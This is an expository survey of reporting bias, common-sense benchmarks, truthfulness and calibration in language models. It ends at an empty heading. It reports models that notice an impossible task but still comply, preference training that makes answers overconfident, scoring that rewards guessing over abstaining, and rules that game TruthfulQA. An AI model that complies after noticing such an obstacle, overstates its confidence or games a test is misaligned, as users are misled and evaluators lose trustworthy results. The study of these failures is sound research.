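A low document count usually means that a fact is obscure, but it can also mean that everyone knows it. *CoLoTa* (2025), a set of common-sense questions about little-known entities, concerns the first kind of rarity. Reporting bias, the tendency to omit the obvious, produces the second. How often something appears in text depends both on how common it is and on how likely people are to mention it:

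$$\text{share in text}(x)=\frac{p(x)\,r(x)}{\sum_y p(y)\,r(y)}.$$

Here *p*(*x*) is how often *x* occurs in the world and *r*(*x*) is the chance that a writer who encounters it will mention it. Suppose that 90% of bananas are yellow and 10% are green, and writers mention the colour of one yellow banana in 100 but one green banana in five. For every 1,000 bananas, the text will describe nine as yellow and 20 as green. A model that fully minimised its loss on this text would give "green" a probability of 69% where a writer names the colour. More text of the same kind would not correct this error, as with Sydney in the example of Australia's capital.

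Before large language models existed, Gordon and Van Durme described the problem in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013) for programs that learn about the world by counting statements in text. In their counts, people "murdered" more often than they "breathed" or "blinked". A program that used these counts to estimate how often things happen would rank murder as more common than breathing.

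Neural networks can do better than raw counts because they generalise. The training text may never say that a particular person breathed, but it contains many sentences that make sense only if people breathe. In *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* (2020), Shwartz and Choi found that pretrained models estimated common but seldom mentioned actions and properties better than the counts would suggest, but overestimated very rare ones, which made the bias worse in those cases.

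Colour allows a more exact comparison, because people can say what colours things usually are. *The World of an Octopus* (Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, 2021) collected such judgements for 521 common objects and compared them with the colours that text mentions and the colours that language models predict. The models' predictions were closer to the text than to people's judgements. The effect was weaker in models also trained on images, which suggests that images supply information about colour that text leaves out.

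## Tests of common sense

Reporting bias keeps many everyday facts out of the training text, but a model may still infer them from what writers take for granted. Researchers check this with questions that almost any adult can answer. In 2019 and 2020 they mostly gave BERT and similar models fill-in-the-blank sentences. By 2026 they were asking assistants for practical advice, such as how to get to a car wash.

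### Filling in the blank

Fill-in-the-blank tests suit BERT because its pretraining consisted largely of predicting missing words. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019), Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues turned entries from several databases into sentences with one word missing, a test they called LAMA. A model scored a point only if it gave the expected word a higher probability than any other. Without further training, BERT-Large got 32.3% of one set of Wikipedia facts right, and 19.2% of common-sense facts from the ConceptNet database.

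The common-sense score partly reflects strict marking. BERT-Large completed "Ravens can" with "fly", matching the database's answer. For "Birds have", it ranked "wings" first but lost the point because the database's answer was "feathers". Some of its other answers are harder to defend, such as rating "cry" above "laugh" when asked what a joke would make you want to do.

Ettinger (2020), in *What BERT Is Not*, tested BERT on sentences from psychological studies of reading. In one, a man can't get the red colour off his face after a woman kisses him, so he asks her to stop wearing that ___. BERT-Large preferred the right word, here "lipstick", to related but wrong words such as "mascara" in 79% of these items. Ettinger also tested negation, using a true and a false ending for each of 18 simple subjects. The model preferred the true ending for all 18 when the sentence was affirmative, choosing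 "bird" over "tree" after "A robin is a". It still preferred "bird" after "A robin is not a", and made the same mistake for the other 17 subjects.

People partly show the same pattern. When readers in the 1983 experiment that supplied these sentences saw "bird" after "A robin is not a", their brain responses in the first half-second were typical of those to an expected word. But the readers could judge the sentence correctly a moment later.

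*Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (Kassner and Schütze, 2020) added negations to the sentences in LAMA. BERT filled the blank after both "Birds can" and "Birds cannot" with "fly". In most comparisons, the rank correlation between a model's predictions for a sentence and for its negation was above 0.85, where 1 would mean the negation left the order of the predictions unchanged. An irrelevant word could affect BERT's prediction more than a negation did, as when it completed "Talk? Birds can" with "talk".

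"Birds cannot fly" is false as a general statement, but "fly" may still be a good prediction for the word after "birds cannot". Writers rarely list what birds can't do, though they do write about penguins and clipped wings. Suppose that "fly" follows "birds cannot" 20% of the time and that hundreds of other endings share the remaining 80%. A model that fully minimised the masked loss would then rank "fly" first. Some of these failures may therefore be the predictions that minimise the pretraining loss. Kassner and Schütze also found that BERT could learn to separate true negated sentences from false ones when fine-tuned on labelled examples, which pretraining doesn't supply.

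### Tests that larger models passed

Two other kinds of test looked harder, but within a few years models scored 90% or more on both. A Winograd schema, named after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, is a sentence such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big". The model has to identify what "it" refers to. Changing "big" to "small" changes the answer, so grammar alone isn't enough to find it. In *WinoGrande* (2019), Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues reported that a successor of BERT, fine-tuned on tens of thousands of similar sentences, solved 90% of the original schemas. In *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019), the task is to choose which of four endings best continues a description of an everyday scene. People chose correctly 95.6% of the time and BERT-Large 47.3%. OpenAI reported 95.3% for GPT-4 in 2023.

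These successes were hard to interpret. When OpenAI published GPT-3 in 2020, it disclosed that 132 Winograd schemas had been in the training text, although the model scored only 2.6 points lower on the schemas without overlap. A language model had written HellaSwag's wrong endings, and the researchers kept the ones that fooled the models of the day, so a stronger model might pass partly by recognising machine-written text. Even with clean data, a high score on either test wouldn't show how a model does when the likely answer is wrong, because the right answer is usually also the most likely continuation.

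### Walking to the car wash

The car-wash question, which prompted Hu and colleagues' set of everyday choices, is a case of this kind. It began with a Mastodon post by a user who had asked Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four told him to walk. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) reports that the company Opper AI put the question to 53 models and most gave the same advice.

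Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, looked for what would correct the error in one model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, using a version of the question in which the car wash was 100 metres away. An interview-coaching system that Jo worked on had correctly answered "drive", and Jo wanted to know which part of its hidden instructions was responsible. One part made the model write out the situation, task, action and result, in that order. Another supplied facts about the user, including that her car was parked in the driveway.

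| Instructions given before the question | First answers that recommended driving |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 20 |
| Role of an expert adviser | 0 of 20 |
| Role and facts about the user | 6 of 20 |
| Role and the four steps | 17 of 20 |
| Role, four steps and facts | 19 of 20 |
| All of these and further background | 20 of 20 |

The last three rows differ by at most three answers, too few to rank them. The gap between 6 and 17 correct answers is much harder to attribute to chance. The facts about the user included that the car was at home, but the model still usually recommended walking. Naming the task seems to have made the difference, because a written goal changes which answer is likely. With the role and the four steps, the model had described a task about the car, such as getting it to the car wash, in all 17 correct answers, and a task about the person in the three wrong ones.

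Claude also seems to have had the knowledge it failed to use. After a wrong answer, Jo asked how the car would get washed if its owner was walking. Without any special instructions, the model corrected itself 95% of the time. Jo concedes that this is a leading question, but the hint works only if the model already connects washing a car with having the car there. About a tenth of the wrong answers even mentioned that the car had to be present. One advised the user to walk and then drive the car through the wash bay on arrival.

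A single question can't show how common such errors are, and this one has lost much of its value as a test because later models may well have trained on the answer. The discussion on the forum Hacker News alone ran to 943 comments.

### Problems built to mislead

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) presents a larger benchmark, SaliTrap, with 1,145 problems. Each describes a task that can't work and includes numbers that suggest a calculation. In some, a tool lacks a property it needs (a slotted spoon for carrying water). Others put a tool where it can't function (a lighter 50 metres under water), ask for something biologically or causally impossible (preventing yesterday's rain by buying umbrellas today), or replace the real thing with a likeness (paying with a photograph of banknotes). To answer correctly, a model must point out the obstacle and must not then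 give a plan that assumes the obstacle doesn't exist.

The researchers tested 12 models, seven of which appear below. The last column is calculated from the other two and leaves out answers that identify the problem only after working through the numbers.

| Model | Avoided the trap | Noticed it but complied | Complied, as a share of these two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.8% | 13.5% | 20% |
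| GPT-5.5 | 45.5% | 21.7% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.7% | 22.9% | 45% |
| GLM-5.1 | 27.1% | 44.0% | 62% |
| Kimi-K2 | 23.9% | 42.4% | 64% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14.4% | 33.2% | 70% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 8.8% | 23.8% | 73% |

Models, especially weaker ones, evidently can notice a problem and still fail to act on it. Wu and colleagues report an even higher rate of compliance, 86.2% for GLM-5.1. But they divide by failures alone, which excludes every case in which the model noticed the trap and declined to go along, so their figure overstates how often models comply after noticing the trap.

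These rates don't measure how well models do in everyday use, because the researchers kept problems that a strong model failed to solve. Language models wrote most of the problems from a few human examples. If the strong model solved one, another model rewrote the text to hide the trap better. A model that scores 54.8% on the final set could still make very few errors on the questions people normally ask.

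In all four categories of the benchmark, models avoided the trap less often when the problem contained more numbers. On average, they avoided 22% of traps involving unsuitable tools and 23% of those involving unsuitable places, compared with 31% in each of the other two categories. GPT-5.5 did best on unsuitable tools, at 52.8%, so how difficult a type of trap is depends partly on the model.

Wu and colleagues argue that the models had the necessary common sense but that the framing of the task suppressed it. To test this, they retested four models on the problems where each had noticed the trap but complied. When they asked only about the underlying fact, without the task, every model responded correctly in more than 90% of cases. Spelling out the trap worked about as well.

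This is good evidence for the cases it covers, but they are the easiest ones for the argument, since a model that mentions a trap has shown that it knows about it. Claude Opus 4.6 noticed the trap and complied anyway on 13.2% of the problems, and failed in other ways on about 41%. The experiment doesn't show how often it had the relevant knowledge in those other failures. Jo's follow-up question concerns only one fact, but it is better evidence on this point because most of the wrong answers there never mentioned that the car had to be present.

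Instructions also helped the two models on which Wu and colleagues tried them. A general request to check whether a task was feasible substantially raised the share of traps avoided. It helped more than a rigid format that required a verdict on feasibility first, perhaps because the models sometimes wrote the verdict and then didn't act on it. But every SaliTrap problem is impossible, so a model that had merely become more likely to call any task impossible would also improve. A fair test of the instruction would include tasks that sound odd but can be done.

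### A wider set of everyday questions

Tang's BrainBench has fewer questions but covers more kinds of problem, with five questions in each of 20 categories. In one question, a user whose internet connection is down asks whether to google the solution or call his provider. In another, a user who needs a boat repaired at a dock 100 metres along the shore asks whether to walk or sail there. Of the eight models tested, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking did best, at 80.3%. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 39.7%, and the newer GPT-5.4 scored 70.7%.

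Questions like the one about the boat were among the hardest. The models averaged 40% on them, and GPT-4o scored zero. Questions about exponential growth were the easiest, at 95%. Tang suggests that the training text contains many classic puzzles of that type, such as the pond whose lily pads double every day. That would fit the link between accuracy and frequency in the training text, but it is a guess, since no one counted the puzzles.

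Some answers changed when the questions were repeated. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the right answer 74.3% of the time but was right on every run for only 58% of the questions. On questions the model gets right only some of the time, a user who asks once gets a correct answer partly by chance. Translating the questions into Chinese lowered the average score only from 66.6% to 64.0%, so quirks of English phrasing can't explain most of the errors.

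Letting the models think for longer raised scores by about three points overall. Tang reports that it lowered scores in some categories, including by 26.7 points for GPT-5.4 on simple physics, and attributes this to overthinking. The evidence for this is thin. The paper mentions ten runs per question, but its total of 300 answers per model implies three, in which case the 26.7-point drop is a difference of four answers out of 15.

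BrainBench also has no formal human baseline. All eight models got the same three questions wrong on every run. Tang believes these are blind spots that all the models share, but people might disagree about the answers too.

### How far models have caught up

SimpleBench consists of 213 multiple-choice questions about space, time, social situations and verbal tricks. One public example gives figures for how many ice cubes someone adds each minute to a pan in which an egg is frying, and asks how many whole cubes are left. *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* reports an average human score of 83.7% on the benchmark.

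By September 2026, the top two models on SimpleBench were scoring above the human average. OpenAI's o1-preview had scored 41.7% in an early round of testing, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview led the leaderboard in November 2025 with 76.4%. Doroshenko noted in a June 2026 newsletter that Claude Fable 5 had raised the record to 81.9%. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.1 first with 86.6% and GPT-6 Astra Pro second with 86.5% as of 8 September.

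That average comes from nine people who each answered 25 questions. Even if we ignore differences between the people, 225 answers give a 95% margin of error of about five percentage points. The leading models have therefore reached the level of ordinary test-takers, but their 2.9-point lead is too small to show that they do better.

The prompt may account for part of the contrast with SaliTrap. Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* reproduces the benchmark's standard prompt, which tells the model to think step by step and to pick "the most realistic answer". This is similar to the request to check feasibility that helped on SaliTrap. BrainBench gave its models no instructions. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra Pro are also newer than any model that Wu and colleagues or Tang tested.

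A model with a high average score can still sometimes fail on questions that users consider trivial. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures how reliably models answer easy questions. The exam, which Google DeepMind released in November, has 544 prompts in 136 families, each made up of a question and three close variants. The top five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single attempt. They got at least one prompt right in every family, but all four right in only 85.8% of families on average. GPT-6.2 Astra had the best result, 92.4%, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026).

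Most of that drop is arithmetic. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors fall at random, it will get four answers in a row right with a probability of

$$0.97^4\approx 0.885.$$

The top models thus seem to make occasional errors in many families but consistently fail few of them. Users would find such errors hard to anticipate. For the weakest of the 18 models, the gap between getting at least one member of a family right and getting all of them right was 80.1 points.

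The exam measures common sense less than its name suggests. Only 16 of the 544 prompts belong to the category for common sense and physical reasoning, and 73% of the wrong answers concerned visual perception. Typical tasks are to count the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them, or to name the colour of the third letter in each word of a neon sign. More reasoning helped much less with these than with text. Kelly and colleagues also kept a question only if at least one of five leading models had failed it at least once in four tries, so the exam, like SaliTrap, leaves out many of the questions that are easy for models.

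Pictures can also test common sense. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) includes a picture of a shelf of law journals, with the question of whether two more books would fit. The existing gaps have room for them, but Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash all got this wrong in every one of three tries. The company chose its examples to illustrate failures, so they don't show how often models fail. They do suggest that adding images to the training data has not supplied everything that text leaves out, although it brought models' ideas about colour closer to people's.

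### What tests of assistants reveal about pretraining

The old tests of BERT show the effects of pretraining more clearly than the 2026 tests do, because BERT had only been pretrained. No later stage could have taught it to put "bird" after "A robin is not a". The models in the 2026 tests were assistants that had also been post-trained, so their failures could come from either stage or from the two together.

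In some answers, a model identified the trap but still complied. Post-training is an obvious possible cause, because raters may favour responses that do what the user asked. Pretraining could also lead to the same answer. In ordinary text, a question full of distances and prices usually comes before a calculation and rarely before a remark that the plan is impossible, because few people write out plans that can't work. Tang similarly attributes the car-wash error to the many examples in which walking to a nearby place is sensible. The cipher experiments found a bias towards likely text, but this explanation of the car-wash error is untested.

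In Jo's tests, Claude's parameters were the same in every condition, but the number of correct answers went from none to 20 out of 20 with extra instructions. Those instructions didn't include the fact that a car must be present to be washed, so Claude must have learned this at some stage of training. The results don't explain why Claude's default answer was to walk, and testing the finished assistant can't show at which stage it acquired that default.

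Comparisons between assistants don't settle this either. GPT-5.4 beat GPT-4o by 31 points on BrainBench, but OpenAI has not published enough about their training text, size or post-training for outsiders to say which of these mattered. Wu and colleagues found that the weaker open models tended to fail on the same SaliTrap problems, while Claude Opus 4.7's failures were the least like those of the other models. They suggest that training recipes affect which problems a model fails. That may be right, but the recipes differ in both pretraining and post-training.

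A better test would give the same questions to a base model and to the assistant made from it. A base model may continue a question with more questions, so researchers would have to compare the probabilities it gives to "walk" and "drive", much as Ettinger did with "bird" and "tree". With a fully open model such as OLMo, they could also count how often the training text recommends walking short distances and how often it mentions that a car has to be at the car wash.

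Testing whether post-training weakens common sense would require fresh questions. Suppose a base model and an assistant each fail half of a large set of problems, independently of each other. If a benchmark keeps only the problems that the assistant failed, the assistant will score zero and the base model 50%. Post-training will then seem to have destroyed common sense, even though the two models did equally well on the full set. SaliTrap and Humanity's First Exam both selected their questions based on the failures of post-trained models, so using them to compare base models with assistants would introduce this kind of bias.

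Gao and colleagues' model had only been pretrained, yet its score on CommonsenseQA depended on which web address preceded the question. The effect was much smaller than in Jo's experiment, and a web address is an unusual kind of framing, but the result shows that context can affect the common sense a model displays even before post-training.

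## Truthfulness and confidence before and after post-training

Researchers have compared base models with the assistants made from them on truthfulness and confidence, a comparison that tests of common sense mostly lack. Post-training cannot have caused a weakness that the base model already shows. If only the assistant shows the weakness, post-training is the likely cause, though it may have built on something the model learned in pretraining.

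### Falsehoods learned from people

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief, across 38 categories including health, law and conspiracy theories. When asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, GPT-3 answered that you may develop arthritis.

Lin and colleagues use the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that has a high probability in the training text. Some false answers have a different cause. When asked to multiply 1,241 by 123, GPT-3 answered 14,812 instead of 152,643. Few writers can have made that mistake, so the model had not learned to multiply. A model that predicts text better should make fewer arithmetic errors but repeat more popular misconceptions.

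Most of the models tested were base models, including GPT-2, GPT-3 and the open models GPT-Neo and GPT-J. The best result came from the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers.

| | True | True and informative | False and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model | 58% | 21% | 42% |
| Person | 94% | 87% | 6% |

Answers such as "No comment" counted as true, and nearly two thirds of the model's true answers were uninformative. The human figures come from one person, who answered 250 of the questions with internet access.

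Within each family, the largest models were generally the least truthful. In the GPT-Neo and GPT-J family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck.

How Lin and colleagues chose the questions could have produced part of this trend. They tested their first questions on the largest GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently got right, which left 437. They used that experience to write the other 380, without testing them first. Two checks suggest that selection is not the main explanation. GPT-Neo and GPT-J, which were not used to select the questions, showed the same trend. When Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary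 trivia, larger models did better. The researchers did not count how often the misconceptions occur in the training text, so the link to frequency is a plausible inference.

### What later models and critics showed

The finding that larger models are less truthful depends on how the questions are asked. Lin and colleagues also ran a multiple-choice version, in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others, and no model clearly beat guessing. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, instead listed the possible answers with letters and had the model choose a letter. They tested Anthropic base models with up to 52 billion parameters, and the larger ones did not do worse. A misconception may be the most likely reply when the model sees only the question, but less likely than the true answer when the model sees both.

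OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared GPT-4's performance on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of popular misconceptions, before and after post-training. The base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5, while the post-trained version did much better, so most of the improvement came from training on human feedback rather than from more capable pretraining.

It is uncertain how much of such gains reflects general truthfulness. Joshi and colleagues' fine-tuning of Alpaca suggested that a model can improve on TruthfulQA by learning to disagree with the question. Alex Turner showed in *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025) that, on the original multiple-choice version, simple rules about the options could in principle pick the correct answer about 80% of the time without the question. The test's creators responded with a new version. TruthfulQA remains good evidence that base models repeat human errors,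 but a high score on the original multiple-choice test is weak evidence that a current assistant is truthful.

### How well base models judge their answers

A model that gives false answers could still be useful if its probabilities showed which answers to doubt. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2020) found that the probabilities of T5, BART and GPT-2 were not well calibrated on question answering.

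Kadavath and colleagues got a much better result from larger base models, again by listing the options with letters. Calibration improved with model size and with a few solved examples in the prompt. The lettered format matters because a model that writes freely has to divide its probability among wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", whereas a letter covers them all.

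When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy fell and calibration became much worse, because even the largest model chose that option too rarely. Adding 20 solved examples did not help. The base model did badly on a task that is closer to abstention than an ordinary multiple-choice question is.

Kadavath and colleagues also had models answer open questions and then judge whether their own answers were true. Without examples, the models assigned "true" a probability near 50% for typical answers. With examples, these probabilities were reasonably well calibrated, and answers that the largest model rated above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers in general. Showing the model five of its attempts before it judged one of them further improved its judgments of short answers.

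In a third experiment, they fine-tuned the model to predict from the question alone whether it would answer correctly. They had it attempt each trivia question 30 times and trained it on the results. Given one trivia question that the model could usually answer and one that it could not, the predictor gave the first a higher score 86% of the time. When the task was to supply the last word of a passage, this fell to 61%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. Training on that task as well raised it to 85%.

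A predictor like this might learn only which questions are hard for any model. To check, the researchers compared two models of similar ability with different pretraining text. Each predictor was slightly better at forecasting which questions its own model could answer than which the other could. Base models therefore contain usable information about what they can answer, some of it specific to the model, but turning that information into a forecast took extra training.

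### Why predicting tokens can calibrate whole answers

Cross-entropy training rewards accurate probabilities for tokens, but it is less obvious why it should give accurate probabilities for meanings. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 responses to each question and grouped them by meaning. If 35 of the 50 mean "Paris", the model's confidence in Paris is 70%. The model is calibrated if, across questions, its confidence in the most common answer matches how often that answer is right.

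Suppose a model's most common answer is right only 60% of the time on all the questions where its confidence is 70%. Shifting some probability away from that answer on each of these questions could then lower the model's loss. Kalai and colleagues use this kind of reasoning to argue that pretraining keeps miscalibration small.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this type would lower its loss. They assume that pretraining finds any such improvement that is easy for the network to learn. The assumption is reasonable, but they can prove only weaker versions of it.

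The adjustment is easy only if the network can predict in advance how likely it is to end up at each answer. To make answers that mean Paris less probable, it has to change the probability of the first token, before the wording is fixed. This seems feasible for a question about a capital but not for a long calculation, because the model has to work through the steps to determine its answer. The theory therefore predicts good calibration when base models answer immediately, but gives no reason to expect it when they reason first.

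More than 650 experiments largely confirmed this, using models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and four sets of questions, two on general facts and two on mathematics. Nearly all base models that replied with a word or a sentence were well calibrated, even those with less than a billion parameters, and more accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. A small base model may answer few questions correctly, but the spread of its responses reflects its low accuracy.

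Base models that reasoned step by step about mathematics were underconfident. The most common answer was almost always right, but it might account for perhaps only 30 of the 50 responses. To test the theory directly, the researchers trained small add-ons to predict a model's distribution of answers from the question alone. Models whose answers were easier to predict this way were better calibrated.

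Nakkiran and colleagues' theory applies only to questions that resemble the training text, so it is compatible with Zucchet and colleagues' finding that their network confidently favoured particular wrong answers about people absent from its training text. A base model's confidence is thus least trustworthy for names it has no information about.

A well-calibrated model can also give false answers, and a user who sees only one response cannot tell how confident the model was. Kalai and colleagues give the extreme case of a model that hallucinates on every question but is perfectly calibrated, because it reports 0% confidence in each wrong answer.

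### How post-training changes confidence

In its GPT-4 report, OpenAI found that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but clearly less so after post-training.

Kadavath and colleagues found the same problem in an assistant trained on human preferences, but they largely corrected it by raising the temperature to 2.5. This adjustment changes a 99% to 1% split between two options to about 86% to 14%, and it never changes which option ranks first. The same temperature worked on three tests, so preference training seems to have exaggerated the model's confidence fairly uniformly without erasing the information behind it.

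Nakkiran and colleagues' comparison of three versions of Mistral-7B, an open model, helps locate the change within post-training. The first version had only been pretrained, the second had also learned from examples of good responses, and the third had then gone through direct preference optimisation, the technique that PretrainRL borrowed. The first two were fairly well calibrated, but the third was not. Learning from examples uses cross-entropy, which penalises misplaced confidence, whereas preference training does not require the model's probabilities to match how often its answers are right. This comparison covers only one model, but in their wider experiments they also found that many post-trained models were overconfident.

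Some assistants often report near-certainty. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) found that GPT-4o mini gave its chosen answer a probability of 100% on 45.7% of the questions in MMLU, a broad academic test, and GPT-4o did so on 22.7%. After a statistical correction, GPT-4o's average gap between confidence and accuracy was at most 4.8 percentage points on every test, so its raw probabilities still contained much of the information needed for well-calibrated confidence.

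Post-training does not always harm calibration. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) compared models that process both images and text before and after fine-tuning, and found that calibration improved on more datasets than it worsened. Calibration can also differ greatly between post-trained models. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), GPT-4 was right 93% of the time on answers to which it gave an average probability of 96%. GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time on answers with a similar probability.

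These comparisons show that pretraining and preference training both contribute to confident false answers. Base models already repeat popular misconceptions and guess at rare facts. On questions like those in their training text, their probabilities usually reflect how likely their answers are to be correct, but preference training often makes those probabilities too extreme.

### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

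Learning from examples may preserve calibration, but it can cause a different problem if the examples contain facts that the base model has not learned. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this with a Google model in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*. They sampled the model's answers to find out which facts it had already learned, then fine-tuned it on question-and-answer sets with different shares of facts it had not.

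The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. As it learned them, it gave more wrong answers to other questions, including some it could answer before, and the increase was roughly proportional to the number of unknown facts learned. Stopping the training early avoided most of the harm, because by then the model had learned the known facts but few of the unknown ones.

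One explanation is that such training teaches a habit as well as a fact. If training rewards a specific reply to a question the model has no stored answer for, the model may learn to give specific replies whether or not it has stored an answer. Another explanation is that the new facts overwrite old ones, as happened when Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned their small network on facts about new people. Teaching the model to abstain on unfamiliar questions would address the habit, and mixing old facts into the new data would address the overwriting.

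Fine-tuning introduces this error, since the base model correctly answered questions that the fine-tuned model answered incorrectly. The error still depends on pretraining, which determines which facts are unfamiliar to the model. A fine-tuning example about a celebrity may harm a small model that never learned the fact without harming a large one.

### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination also persists because of how developers measure progress. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of the ten popular tests they examined, only WildBench gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even WildBench might give "I don't know" 3 or 4 points out of 10, while its instructions allow 5 or 6 for a fair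 response that contains factual errors.

A penalty for errors changes the best strategy. Suppose a right answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing and a wrong answer costs *L* points. If the chance of being right is *p*, the expected score for answering is

$$p-L(1-p),$$

which is above zero only if

$$p>\frac{L}{1+L}.$$

If a correct answer earns one point and an error loses three, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. At 80%, answering earns 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points on average, while at 70% it loses 0.2.

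| Cost of an error | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

Kalai and colleagues suggest stating the penalty for wrong answers in the question, as human exams often do. The right penalty depends on the use. They point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the load limit of a lift. A model told the penalty can guess when guessing is harmless and abstain otherwise.

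Stating the scoring rule in the prompt reversed the order of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Without the rule, o4-mini got more answers right than GPT-5-mini, 20.6% against 16.0%, because it hardly ever abstained. When the prompt included the rule that only right answers earn credit and advice to give a best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%. Without the rule, GPT-5-mini had abstained when it was unsure, including on some questions it could answer correctly.

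### A consistency check on SimpleQA

Kalai and colleagues tested whether accuracy scores would discourage a useful safeguard, using all 4,326 SimpleQA questions and four assistants. With the safeguard, a model answered each question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer, and if not, it abstained. The table shows the results with and without this check when the prompt did not mention scoring. The share of wrong answers is calculated from the other two figures.

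| Model | Right | Wrong | Score if an error costs one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.43 → 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.05 → 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.02 → 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.07 → 0.14 |

For Gemini, the check removed 19 percentage points of wrong answers and 10 of right ones. For all four models, a developer would reject the check if they looked only at accuracy, but adopt it if they subtracted a point for each wrong answer.

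Stating the scoring rule in the prompt removed the conflict. The check raised Gemini's score from 0.46 to 0.55 when the prompt specified a one-point penalty for errors, and raised its accuracy from 0.71 to 0.73 when the prompt specified no penalty. The other three models also gained under both rules. But the safeguard differed slightly between the two rules. Abstaining is pointless when errors carry no penalty, so the researchers had the model choose the better of its two answers instead. The gain in accuracy therefore came from having a second attempt to choose from.

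Results under the stated rule also showed how much the models overrate their answers. With penalties of three and nine points, all four models scored below zero without the check, although the prompt told them when to abstain. Always answering "I don't know" would have scored higher. The models abstained more as the penalty rose in all but one case, but still far too rarely.

These results show what accuracy scores would favour, but not that such scores caused the models' present habits. All four models were finished assistants, and their developers have not published how each test score affected training. Researchers could measure the effect directly by training two assistants from the same base model, one rewarded for accuracy alone and the other penalised for errors, and comparing how often each gives false answers.

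### Signals of truth and familiarity inside models

Besides a model's outputs, such as its answers and probabilities, researchers can examine its internal activations for a difference between true and false, or between known and unknown. If a classifier can predict the model's errors from these activations, they contain information about errors. To learn whether the model uses that information, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

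In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark tested Meta's LLaMA base models on simple statements, such as which country a city is in. The models' internal values for true and false statements formed separate groups, and a linear classifier trained on one topic often worked on others. Shifting the values from one group towards the other made the model treat false statements as true, or true ones as false. These models had only been pretrained, so predicting text must have been enough to produce the distinction, as it was in Ravfogel and colleagues' toy model. Because the statements were uncontroversial, the experiment does not settle how a model represents a misconception that many writers share.

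Ferrando and colleagues, in *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), looked for internal signs of whether a model is familiar with a subject, rather than whether a statement is true. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal values into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features were active for athletes, films or cities that the model could recall facts about, and others for ones that it could not. Strengthening the "unknown" features made the assistant decline questions about famous people, and strengthening the "known" features made it invent facts about people who do not exist.

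The researchers had found these features in the base model, yet changing them altered what the assistant did. Apparently, pretraining had produced a signal of familiarity, and post-training had linked it to declining to answer. This is some of the clearest evidence of what each stage contributes, because the researchers intervened on the features and studied both the base model and the assistant.

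Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in its assistant Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead to a "can't answer" response are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. The model answers basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines to answer when asked about Michael Batkin, an invented person. When the researchers suppressed the "can't answer" features for the Batkin question, the model named a sport.

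A hallucination can arise when a name is familiar enough to switch off the default of declining to answer, but the model has not stored the relevant fact. This is consistent with the many errors that Hu and colleagues' models made about scientists they had plenty of information on. The default probably comes from post-training, since little in pretraining trains a model to decline. Anthropic traced only individual examples in one model, so its results cannot show what share of hallucinations begin this way.

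### Neurons that predict hallucination

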